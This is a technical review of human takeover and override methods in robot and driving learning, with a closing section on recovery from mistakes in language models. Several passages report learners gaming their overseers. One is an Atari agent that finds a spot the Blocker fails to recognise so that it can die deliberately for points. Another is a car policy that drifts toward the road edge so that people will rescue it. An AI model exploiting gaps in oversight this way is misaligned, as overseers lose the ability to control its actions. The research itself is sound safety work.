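AGSA had the fewest harms in training and required the least attention. GAIL, which imitates demonstrations by trial and error with nobody to stop it, caused about 25,900 harms over 2 million steps, or 13 per 1,000 steps, compared with 2.6 for AGSA. In this comparison, human takeover was associated with a much lower rate of harm and a shorter training period.

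Xue and colleagues also derive a bound on the harm that the person and the learner cause together:

$$C_{\text{team}} \;\le\; \min\{C_{\text{human}},\, C_{\text{learner}}\} + \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Each $C$ is a discounted total of harm, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the model that AGSA builds from people's judgements. If that model is accurate, the team is nearly as safe as its safer member. The model has to be very accurate, because the bound multiplies $\varepsilon$ by 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound applies to the team, so it covers only the training period.

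Some harms are too serious to allow even once. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent every catastrophe while an agent learned to play Atari games. They chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. For about four and a half hours, one of two team members watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions. The team then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate these vetoes, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

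Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents supervised by the human and then the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in many ways, the rate fell from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000. All these catastrophes could be avoided at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues left out catastrophes in which the decisive mistake comes hundreds of frames earlier, because a person watching for immediate danger would miss that mistake.

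### Harm after the human leaves

In the HACO study, HG-DAgger had only 38 collisions in training, but its policy then finished just 4 per cent of its test drives and collided 2.38 times per drive. At that rate, about 16 drives alone would cause as many collisions as all of training. Unlike IWR, HG-DAgger gives no extra weight to takeovers, and Li and colleagues blame this for the poor test results. This was a single run with one supervisor, so it's weak evidence about HG-DAgger in general, but it shows that safety during training and the safety of the trained policy can differ greatly.

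A learner can even come to depend on being rescued. HACO assigns high value to situations in which the person acts, so a car that wants high value has a reason to get the person to take over. To counter this, HACO charges a cost at the first step of each takeover:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a^{R}\cdot a^{H}}{\lVert a^{R}\rVert\,\lVert a^{H}\rVert},$$

where $a^R$ is the car's action and $a^H$ the person's, each a pair of numbers for steering and speed. The cost is 0 when the two actions point the same way and 2 when they are opposite. When Li and colleagues removed the cost, the car drove straight at the edge of the road. In training the person had always caught it there. Alone, it completed no test drives.

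The full version of HACO did much better, with 0.79 collisions per drive. This was about the same as SAC, which had learned from thousands of crashes, but still five times the human driver's rate. In another simulator, CARLA, a HACO car trained in one town had 11.8 safety violations when driving in a second town, compared with 80.8 for a reinforcement learner. Both reached their destination 35 per cent of the time. Some of HACO's safety may come from caution, because the supervisors usually slowed the car down to rescue it, and the trained car drove slowly and often gave way at junctions.

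AGSA's results are less encouraging. Its policy caused 5.78 harms per drive, so nine drives would cause roughly as many harms as all of training. Policies that barely move have fewer chances to hit anything, so harms per drive are hard to compare. A rough correction is to divide by the driving score, which mostly reflects progress along the route. AGSA then caused about 2.2 harms per 100 points, RLIF 2.3 and plain behaviour cloning 1.9. The AGSA car got further than the behaviour-cloned one but, by this measure, drove no more safely.

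HG-DAgger's original tests also measured the finished policy. On the real car, each policy drove about a kilometre past the same five layouts of simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little driving to support firm conclusions. A policy that averages three collisions per kilometre would still have about a 5 per cent chance of driving one kilometre without a collision. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods, as measured by both collisions and road departures.

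Further training can undo the safety a learner has acquired. Saunders and colleagues at first blocked an agent's catastrophes, then only penalised them. Its catastrophe rate settled at a low level but never reached zero. To find out why, they counted how often a supervised Pong agent attempted a catastrophe that the Blocker prevented. It did so in about 1 episode in 80 while it was learning, in about 1 in 330 with learning switched off, and in none when it also always picked its most probable action. The agent seemed to forget how bad catastrophes were as it kept learning. An engineer who removes the human should therefore also stop the training, or keep checking the policy as it changes.

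### When the machine overrides the human

Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, gave the final say to a machine. Twenty people flew a simulated lunar lander, which tips over easily, across open ground, past moving obstacles and through a narrow gap. Each person attempted 30 flights alone and 30 with a safety controller. The controller knew how to stay upright and away from obstacles, but it didn't know where the person wanted to go. It chose the lander's command $u$ from the person's command $u_H$ and its own safe command $u_S$:

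$$u = \begin{cases} u_S & \text{if the lander is in danger} \\ u_H & \text{if it is safe and } u_H \cdot u_S \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The product $u_H \cdot u_S$ is negative when the two commands point in broadly opposite directions. Even when the lander was safe, the controller ignored the person's command if the person steered left and the controller would have gone right.

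People completed 96.0 per cent of flights safely with the controller and 38.5 per cent without it. This is strong evidence that a machine can protect a person from their mistakes. But no learner was flying, so the result has no bearing on whether a person can protect a learner from its mistakes. The controller also differs from a human supervisor because it reacts immediately, but only to the dangers that an engineer wrote into its formula.

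Broad and colleagues then cloned a policy from the successful assisted flights. In the narrow gap, this policy could not avoid the obstacles on its own, but it got through when the safety controller stayed on. Training on assisted flights had not made the policy safe without the controller, so the gain in imitation does not support the second claim about override.

The study makes a similar claim about people. People who had flown with the controller first completed 18 per cent of their unassisted flights through the gap, while those who began unassisted completed none. Across all three settings the figures were 46 and 34 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group also had 30 more flights of practice before flying unassisted, so the protection itself may not explain their better results.

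### Late, tired and mistaken overrides

Suppose a car is drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second and is 0.9 metres from the edge of its lane. It will leave the lane in 1.8 seconds. If the person takes 1 to 1.5 seconds to notice, decide and turn the wheel, 0.3 to 0.8 seconds remain.

The person also has to steer harder the longer they take. If $v$ is the sideways speed, $d$ the space and $t_r$ the reaction time, the sideways deceleration needed to stop the drift at the edge is

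$$\frac{v^2}{2\,(d - v\,t_r)}.$$

| Reaction time | Space left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.40 m | 0.31 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 0.15 m | 0.83 m/s² |
| 1.7 s | 0.05 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1.8 s or more | none | too late |

An extra half-second of delay nearly triples the deceleration needed, although the car can still brake that hard. Another 0.2 seconds triples it again. A supervisor who intervenes late but still saves the car therefore records a violent swerve for the learner to copy, which may be one source of the jerky driving that Spencer and colleagues found in HG-DAgger.

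These reaction times are not overestimates. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues took an average of 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, even though they had slowed the game down and had nothing else to do.

One remedy is for the machine to slow down when its uncertainty is high. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Shared Autonomy System with Hierarchical Conservative Skill Inference* that the usual arrangement ignores tiredness, misjudgement and late takeovers. Their robot arm divides each movement by $1+\xi$, where $\xi$ runs from 0 (low uncertainty) to 1 (high uncertainty), so it can slow to half speed. If the car halved its sideways drift, it would take 3.6 seconds to leave the lane. This method does not help when the policy is mistaken but $\xi$ is low, because the machine then barely slows down.

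#### Lateness distorts the lesson

A late takeover also misleads the learner about which action was wrong. The car may already have started to correct itself when the person steps in, and the learner then treats the correction as the mistake. HACO's cost formula reduces this risk by assigning a low cost to actions that resemble the person's. When Li and colleagues assigned a fixed cost to every takeover instead, the car learned to stay at its starting point.

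*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a slow supervisor as someone who intervenes when the errors in a recent window of time add up to more than a threshold. Suppose the window is five steps long and a car errs by 0.1 at each step. With a threshold of 0.3, the supervisor intervenes at the fourth step. With a threshold of 0.5, they never intervene, because the errors in a window never total more than 0.5. This supervisor catches a sudden swerve but can miss a slow, steady drift.

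Software can partly repair biased corrections afterwards. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues had 76 people correct a simulated car's steering in recorded calibration drives, for which a planning program had worked out the best steering. A neural network learned how each person's corrections differed from the best steering. Some people turned the wheel too far or not far enough, and some responded too early or too late. Another 42 people did the same calibration drives and then taught a car to reach an orange ball without hitting anything.

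The network brought the second group's calibration answers about 38 per cent closer to the ideal. Cars that learned from the adjusted corrections reached the ball 2.1 times as often as cars trained with ordinary DAgger. The advantage was larger for people who tended to respond late, but lateness accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation between people (correlation 0.36).

Schrum and colleagues tested corrections that the car recorded but did not carry out, as in DAgger, so people may have erred more than they would in a real takeover. Their network also adjusts each recorded correction using what the person did shortly afterward. That can improve the training data, and so perhaps the final policy, but it can't make a person take over sooner.

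#### Wrong corrections and long shifts

Even a prompt takeover may not improve on what the robot was doing. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in teleoperating robots supervised about 2,000 runs across three simulated tasks. Judged against a reference estimate of the best achievable result, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. This is a harsh test, because a step backwards can score badly even when it is part of a good recovery. The test also measures progress on the task, so it can miss the benefit of a clumsy correction that prevents damage.

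Handing control to a human can itself be dangerous when the robot's body is complicated. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, treats human takeovers as a mixture of good and bad, and cites work in which a mismatch at takeover made a robot hand jump abruptly. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a way to prevent such jumps in a robot hand that follows a person's glove. The hand starts from its own position at takeover and copies only the glove's movement from that point.

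Human mistakes also spread to any network that imitates the supervisor. An early Blocker for Road Runner eventually let through one death per 500 frames. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its training data, retrained it, and cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

They also worked out how much watching a Blocker requires:

$$\text{human time} = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

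where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong this was $0.8 \times 166 \times 120$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent that good would have meant about 110 days of watching. A better learner gives its supervisor fewer examples and more hours in which nothing happens.

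Nobody in these driving studies supervised for that long. Li and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour and Xue and colleagues' no more than 30 minutes, both followed by at least three hours' rest. Cai and colleagues tested their preview method with five students, who each practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. The results therefore describe rested supervisors, some of them well practised. Xue and colleagues' students rated the concentration they needed at 4.5 to 4.7 out of 5 when they had to watch constantly, and at 1.6 with AGSA, so performance could well decline over a full shift.

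### Situations the learner never sees

When a person takes over early, the learner does not encounter the situations that would have followed its mistake, so nobody knows how it will behave in them once the person is gone.

In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, the policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre from starts below the doubt threshold and about 7.5 from starts above it, which is the twelvefold difference mentioned earlier. From the riskier starts, the policy also left the road 20 times as often, and stayed off it for 3.7 seconds at a time instead of 1.6. These weren't the worst possible situations, because Kelly and colleagues excluded unrealistically dangerous starts. However, some of the gap must exist because the riskier starts are harder for any driver.

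How much this matters depends on how often the policy ends up in such places. If 1 per cent of equally long runs began above the threshold, the overall rate would be about 0.68 collisions per kilometre, only slightly more than 0.6. At 10 per cent it would be 1.3.

A learner may also find gaps in the override. In Road Runner, the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The early Blocker recognised the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position that looked unlike the Blocker's examples. A policy trained only to imitate isn't rewarded for finding such gaps, but it can still drift into them.

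HACO's results are the best reply to the objection. SAC had about 2,760 collisions in training and HACO only 30, yet they collided about equally often when they drove alone. A policy evidently doesn't need to crash many times to reach that level of safety, since it can also avoid harm by staying out of situations it can't handle. When a situation is impossible to recover from, avoiding it is the only thing worth learning. But the same program generated the training and test scenes, so the test provides little evidence about rare emergencies.

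The expert can also take over later. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) compared six fixed takeover times in a simulated task where a robot opens a drawer, with the same amount of expert data for each. After training, the robot succeeded 42 per cent of the time if the expert had taken over immediately and 78 per cent if the expert had waited until step 80. An immediate takeover is practically a full demonstration, so this mainly confirms that learners benefit from situations they have created themselves. It doesn't show that they need the worst ones, and Spencer and colleagues' simulated supervisors did best when they were neither strict nor lenient. On a real road, waiting would improve the policy but make training more dangerous, which is a reason to do it in simulation.

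A learner might instead use takeovers to predict danger it has never experienced. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, a foot pedal records at every time step whether the person is in control. A network learns from these records to predict when a person would take over, and the robot's training then discourages actions that lead to those situations. The prediction is least certain in situations that people have never let the robot enter.

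Engineers can also keep an overseer after training. Saunders and colleagues never switch off the Blocker, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, with a human as backup. The combined system may well be safe, but that doesn't mean the policy has become safe to run without an overseer.

To support the stronger claim, researchers have to test the policy without help in situations that the supervisor used to prevent. Kelly and colleagues did a version of this by starting their simulated car in places where its policy had high uncertainty. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a policy fails less than 1 per cent of the time from a particular kind of start takes about 300 runs without a failure.

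## Combining overrides with learning from reward

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, argue that human corrections help with a robot's large mistakes but are not enough on their own, because taking over disrupts the run, even expert operators correct inconsistently, and corrections don't improve subtle qualities such as speed. When the researchers taught a robot to fold T-shirts, operators found it hard to correct as it approached the speed of the people who had recorded its demonstrations, so it practised without corrections.

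An operator can also correct the wrong step. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the same work, *π\*0.6* (2025), gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. A robot that grasps the portafilter at a bad angle later struggles to insert it. A person who takes over at that point demonstrates a better insertion, although the mistake was the grasp. Reinforcement learning has tools for finding which earlier action caused a later result, a problem called credit assignment.

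### How RECAP works

Amin and colleagues' method, RECAP, adds reinforcement learning to human takeovers. It starts with a vision-language-action model that has trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and then on demonstrations of the task at hand. It continues as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. In some runs, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. People label each run a success or a failure.
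3. The computer trains a value function, a network that predicts from the camera images how many steps remain until the task succeeds.
4. The computer uses these predictions to mark each action as good or bad.
5. The policy trains on all the data, with the mark as an extra input.
6. The robot performs the task with that input set to "good". The whole cycle can then repeat.

The reward is −1 for each step, with a large penalty at the end of a failed run. The value function $V$ therefore predicts the negative of the number of steps remaining and gives very low values to situations that lead to failure.

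The mark depends on an action's advantage, which measures whether things went better or worse than predicted. If $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, the advantage is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t).$$

The formula covers the next 50 steps, which take the robot one second. Suppose the value function predicts that 4,000 steps remain, and a second later it predicts 3,900. The advantage is $-50 - 3{,}900 + 4{,}000 = 50$, because the robot made two seconds' progress in one. If the prediction had stayed at 4,000, the advantage would have been −50.

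An action counts as good if its advantage is above a threshold. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own data passes. For T-shirts, where the robot was reliable but slow, they let only about 10 per cent pass.

The mark allows the policy to train on bad actions without preferring them. Suppose the robot grasps a cup by the rim in 80 per cent of runs and by the handle in 20 per cent. Rim grasps earn a good mark 30 per cent of the time, and handle grasps 80 per cent. Among grasps marked good, the share that use the handle is

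$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = 0.4.$$

With the input set to "good", the robot would use the handle twice as often as before. Engineers can strengthen this effect. Training hides the mark 30 per cent of the time, so the policy also learns how common each action is overall. At run time, engineers can then choose actions with probability proportional to

$$\pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o, \text{good})}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

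The robot uses the handle 40 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 64 per cent of the time with $\beta = 2$. A high $\beta$ can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so Amin and colleagues use 1 by default.

### Why human corrections always count as good

When a human is in control, RECAP ignores the value function and marks every action as good. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if the experts' corrections are always good.

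The rule prevents errors in the value function from causing recoveries to be marked as bad. Suppose the gripper has missed a cup, but the value function hasn't detected the miss and predicts 2,000 steps to go. The operator takes a second to open the gripper and lift it clear, and the prediction rises to 2,100. The advantage is $-50 - 2{,}100 + 2{,}000 = -150$, so without the rule the computer would mark the retreat as bad. A policy that runs with its input set to "good" would then learn to avoid the movement needed to recover. If the value function had detected the miss, it would have predicted failure before the retreat, and the retreat would have had a high advantage.

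The same rule also makes the policy treat a clumsy correction as good, and Amin and colleagues say that the quality of corrections varies. They report that the rule was useful but give no comparison with a version in which the value function scores human actions. *ALOE* (2026) and *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) kept the rule when they rebuilt RECAP for their own robots. *ROVE* treats takeovers as a mixture of good and bad, and its own method does not use the rule.

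The rule applies only to the human's part of the run. The value function still scores the robot's actions just before the takeover, so RECAP can mark them as bad, whereas IWR trains the policy to imitate them.

### Laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot. The table gives the time limit for each task, the number of practice runs, and the change compared with the same model before it practised on the robot. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

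| Task | Runs without takeovers | Runs with takeovers | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50% |
| Fold varied laundry, 500 s | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso, 200 s | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assemble and label a box, 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |

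After practice, the success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Box assembly got slower after the first round and improved only after the second, when the robot folded the box in time in about 90 per cent of runs and labelled it in about as many. The researchers also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight.

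The training method mattered too. On the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues applied two other reinforcement-learning methods, AWR and PPO, to the same data. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP.

### How much did the overrides contribute?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of overrides. The gains on varied laundry and espresso came from the robot's own runs and the human corrections together. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to replace the runs that included takeovers with the same number of runs that didn't, and also test a policy that only copied the corrections.

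The T-shirt result shows that a robot can become faster without any corrections, but this robot was already reliable. In another test, the robot learned to avoid a specific mistake, but it's unclear whether it did so from reward alone. It had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed, and after two rounds it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test.

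Direct comparisons between RECAP-style learning and plain copying have produced conflicting results. *SimPT* (2026) compared methods on seven simulated tasks. HG-DAgger, which only copies the human's actions, succeeded in 82.1 per cent of runs, RECAP in 76.5 per cent and the starting policy in 67.3 per cent. With a simpler way of collecting the data, RECAP fell to 66.6 per cent, slightly below the starting policy, while HG-DAgger still reached 80.2 per cent. The paper's explanation is that a value function can overfit when it has little data, which makes the marks unreliable. Physical Intelligence had first trained its value function on its huge collection of demonstrations.

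*Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement (2026)* found the opposite on a real robot. Its method, RAPolicy, keeps learning from reward while the robot works. With the same training time, RAPolicy raised success over several tasks from 52 to 88 per cent, while HG-DAgger reached 70 per cent and needed more interventions. The largest gain was in stacking, from 3 successes in 20 trials to 15. With only 10 trials per task, the lead over HG-DAgger is less certain than the improvement on the starting policy. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because RAPolicy and RECAP are different methods, but they show that adding reward doesn't guarantee better results than copying.

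### Treating a takeover as a penalty

A learner can get a reward signal from the takeover itself, so nobody has to write a formula that defines success. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid that situation. In RLIF, the last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other action gets 0.

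Reinforcement learning then lowers the value of earlier actions that led to the takeover. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads to a takeover 20 steps later has a value of about −0.82. In Expert Intervention Learning, by contrast, someone must decide in advance how many steps before a takeover count as bad.

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation with experts of very different ability. In the table, 100 is the score of a good reference policy.

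| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a pen in a robot hand | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turn a pen in a robot hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walk on two legs | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walk on two legs | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hop on one leg | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hop on one leg | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF far outperformed the weak experts because it learned from when they stepped in. But these experts were unusual in that their actions came from a poor policy, while a separate value function, which could be much better, determined when they took over. When the researchers made the value function less accurate, RLIF's results got worse. Copying the expert's actions could also work well when the expert was good and took over often. A version of HG-DAgger scored 113 when the best walking expert took over at random, with 85 per cent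 probability at each step.

Their theory has the same structure. Let $\pi^*$ be the best possible policy, $\pi_E$ the expert's own policy and $\pi_J$ the policy that the expert uses as a standard when judging the robot. Under their assumptions about when the expert steps in, RLIF's shortfall is at most

$$\min\big\{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_J),\; J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_E)\big\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

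where $\delta$ is how large a fault the expert tolerates and $\epsilon$ is a rate of disagreement with the two policies. The bound for DAgger contains only the gap to $\pi_E$, so a good judge who performs badly helps RLIF but not DAgger.

With real human takeovers, a robot arm using RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, succeeding every time after six rounds, or 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success in seven rounds. These results are encouraging for short tasks, but RLIF did much less well in Xue and colleagues' driving study, where the supervisors were inexperienced students.

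### Corrections as examples for reinforcement learning

HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning (2024)*, was an influential way to combine human corrections with reward on real robots. It stores all the robot's experience in one collection, and the demonstrations and a second copy of the corrections in another. Each training batch draws equally from both, which gives the corrections extra weight, as in IWR. But the learner still uses reward to estimate how good each action was.

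HIL-SERL can require a lot of human work. In *UniIntervene++*'s tests on five real tasks, HIL-SERL reached 83.7 per cent success, but the operator controlled the robot for 54 per cent of the training steps. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, gave it a few dozen practice runs on two longer tasks. The operator had control more than 90 per cent of the time, and the trained policy never succeeded. Zhao and colleagues consider that number of runs far too small for HIL-SERL, because it trains a task-specific policy from scratch.

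### Corrections as a constraint

Zhao and colleagues keep the parameters of a pretrained model, π0.5, fixed. They use reinforcement learning to train a small additional network that adjusts the model's actions. Human corrections limit how far the adjustments can go.

People correct some parts of a movement more consistently than others. When operators corrected a robot plugging in a phone charger, the spread of their corrections was about three times as large in one joint as in another. BEE therefore trains a model to predict the human's correction for each part of the action, together with its spread. If $a_i$ is part $i$ of the policy's action, $\hat a_i$ the predicted human version, $\sigma_i$ the spread and $D$ the number of parts, training tries to keep

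$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{a_i - \hat a_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

below a fixed limit. Suppose the policy differs from the human by 0.1 in two joints. If the spread is 0.1 in the first and 0.3 in the second, the first contributes 1 to the sum and the second about 0.11. The policy has to follow the human closely where people agree, and can use reward to find something better where they don't.

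The table shows success rates over 60 trials. RLT is another reinforcement-learning method that keeps the large model fixed, but in its training data the human's correction replaces the model's proposal.

| Task | Before practice | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 37% | 73% | 90% |
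| Put a bowl on a plate (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% |

Zhao and colleagues also trained the phone-charging policy to copy the corrections, using a version of DAgger. Its success rate fell from 90 to 63 per cent, far too large a drop to be due to chance. This is the clearest evidence here that copying corrections can damage a policy, although it comes from one task that the robot already did well. BEE also left the large model unchanged, which may have protected its original skill.

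### Software that takes over

UniIntervene++ hands most of the operator's work to software. A scheduling network chooses between three controllers:

- The policy that is learning the task.
- A controller that steers the robot back to a point on a successful demonstration.
- A program for the task that combines simple movements, such as "open the gripper", using estimates of where the objects are.

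The scheduler learns from reward which choice works best, and receives a small penalty whenever it calls for help. It may rely on the helpers and never detect that the policy has improved. The system therefore sets aside periods when the policy must act without help, and lengthens them after repeated successes.

When the gripper closed without catching a ring, an earlier system, AutoSERL, moved the arm back to the demonstrated path but left the gripper closed, so the robot carried on without the ring. In the same situation, the task program in UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper, realigned it and tried again.

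After training, the policies succeeded in 89.7 per cent of runs, and people had controlled the robot for only 0.77 per cent of the training steps. But people and automated help together controlled it for 56 per cent of those steps, slightly more than people did under HIL-SERL, so the policies still needed help during training. The system also relied on a program designed for the task, so engineering replaced some of the operator's work.

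On the two tasks where the researchers removed parts of the system, a learner without any help scored zero, as did one without the task program. When the only reward is for finishing, a robot that never finishes has nothing to learn from. Amin and colleagues make the related point that corrections can show a robot solutions it would be unlikely to find by itself.

### What π0.7 does with failed and flawed runs

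In π0.7, the labels for quality and mistakes serve the same purpose as RECAP's good or bad mark. Ai and colleagues also record the length of each run and include all these labels in the model's instruction. When the robot is working, the instruction specifies the highest quality, no mistakes, and a speed that only about the fastest 15 per cent of recorded runs reached.

Ai and colleagues tested the labels on recordings of people folding laundry. They trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the recordings and on all of them, each with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell, whereas more data could make the models trained without labels worse. The labels therefore let engineers keep flawed recordings that they would otherwise have to discard.

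A single π0.7 model matched the specialist models that RECAP had trained for laundry, espresso and boxes, and was faster on some tasks. It had trained on the specialists' own runs, so it still depended on reinforcement learning. Ai and colleagues didn't test what the human takeovers in its training data contributed.

### The price of learning from failure

A learner that depends on reward has to fail to find out how bad failure is. Zhao and colleagues note that every run on a real robot takes time and wears out the hardware. The two rounds of box assembly in the RECAP experiments contained 1,920 runs, which would take 320 robot-hours if each lasted the full ten minutes allowed. People also had to label the results and reset the equipment. *SOP* (2026) shortens the wait between a failure and an improved policy by updating the model continuously while a fleet of robots works, but it still requires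 the robots to fail.

Serious failures can also be too rare to learn from. If a robot drops the portafilter in 1 per cent of its runs, the 414 espresso runs without takeovers would include only about four drops. *RePO-VLA* (2026) makes the same point about RECAP's data, which contain fewer severe failures than data from runs in which people deliberately cause slips and displace objects. Staged failures may therefore be more useful than practice for learning to handle a rare mistake.

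A timely takeover can prevent damage and still teach the learner. RLIF penalizes the learner when the operator steps in, so the cup doesn't have to break. RECAP handles this case less well, because if the operator catches the cup and the run succeeds, people label it a success, and the value function may learn that a slipping cup usually ends well. Marking the operator's actions as good doesn't correct that prediction.

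Companies that already use these robots keep a human available. Physical Intelligence (2026) includes an account by Ultra, whose robots pack customers' orders in warehouses. One robot worked a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy, with people stepping in remotely when it got into difficulty. Ultra uses the data from those interventions to improve the next model. Weave, which runs laundry-folding robots, halved its interventions per load when its data became part of the model's early training. That result reflects all of Weave's data, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the interventions.

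## Missing recovery in language models and software agents

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The situation is all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network that gives each possible token a probability. Engineers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions by training it further to predict each token from the tokens before it. This is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss.

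Worked solutions contain even less recovery than robot recordings. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that writers who notice an error in an article delete it. A finished proof normally contains no wrong turns, whereas a missed grasp stays in a robot recording unless the operator cuts it out. Language model researchers call the resulting covariate shift "exposure bias".

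### How text differs from robot control

Tokens are discrete, so a student model can match its teacher exactly, as Foster and colleagues' more favourable theory requires. But a mistake stays in the text the model reads at every later step. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the familiar quadratic worst case for this setting.

A robot can return to a familiar situation by lifting its gripper clear of a cup. A language model can't do this by writing more text, because the mistake remains in the text it continues from. Unless software deletes the mistake, the model has to learn to continue from text that contains it.

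The same is true of a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. It can restore a file, but the failed edit remains in its history. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes covariate shift in the code from covariate shift in the history.

Undoing a step is often easy, but not always. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that some participants stopped an agent to prevent mistakes it could not reverse. Expert corrections are also easier to get than in robotics, because a stronger model can act as the expert and correct thousands of runs without fatigue.

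### Training on inserted mistakes

Ye and colleagues tested whether examples of correction help. They used a program that generates arithmetic word problems with step-by-step solutions, in which each step names a quantity and calculates it. The most common mistake was to name a quantity before calculating the values it depends on.

A model trained only on correct solutions often had internal signs that it was calculating a quantity before it was ready to. A small classifier applied to the network's internal values could tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate, although it caught only about 60 per cent of the model's mistakes. The model's accuracy hardly improved when the researchers used the classifier to delete bad steps and let the model try again at random, up to ten times per solution.

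They then put mistakes into the training data. Before each step, the program inserted a wrong quantity with probability $p$, followed by a marker that means "go back". It could insert several in a row, so the average number of mistakes per step was $p/(1-p)$, which is one at $p = 0.5$. The table shows accuracy on problems that need 23 operations, whereas the training problems needed at most 15.

| Training | Accuracy |
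|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 78% |
| Correct solutions only, with detection and random retries | 80% |
| Inserted mistakes, $p = 0.2$ | 92% |
| Inserted mistakes, $p = 0.5$ | 94% |
| Fake mistakes copied from later steps, $p = 0.2$ | 91% |
| Fake mistakes copied from later steps, $p = 0.5$ | 61% |
| Correct solutions, then light fine-tuning on inserted mistakes | 63–79% |
| Correct solutions, then full training on inserted mistakes | 88% |

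The models trained from the start on solutions with inserted mistakes used the same amount of text as the model trained on correct solutions, so their training covered fewer problems. They still did better, and they rarely copied the mistakes. With $p = 0.2$, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem.

Random mistakes are hard to copy because they are spread over many options. Suppose a step can begin in two correct ways or eight wrong ways, and half the recorded examples begin wrongly. If the examples are spread evenly within each group, each correct beginning has a probability of 25 per cent and each wrong one about 6 per cent, so a model that picks the most probable option begins correctly. A mistake is much easier to copy when a robot operator makes the same bad approach every time.

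Creating the fake mistakes required no understanding of the problem. The program took a quantity from later in the solution and inserted it too early, even if the model could already have calculated it. This imitates the model's most common mistake, which probably helps explain why it worked. Inserting any unused quantity from the problem instead gave a smaller gain.

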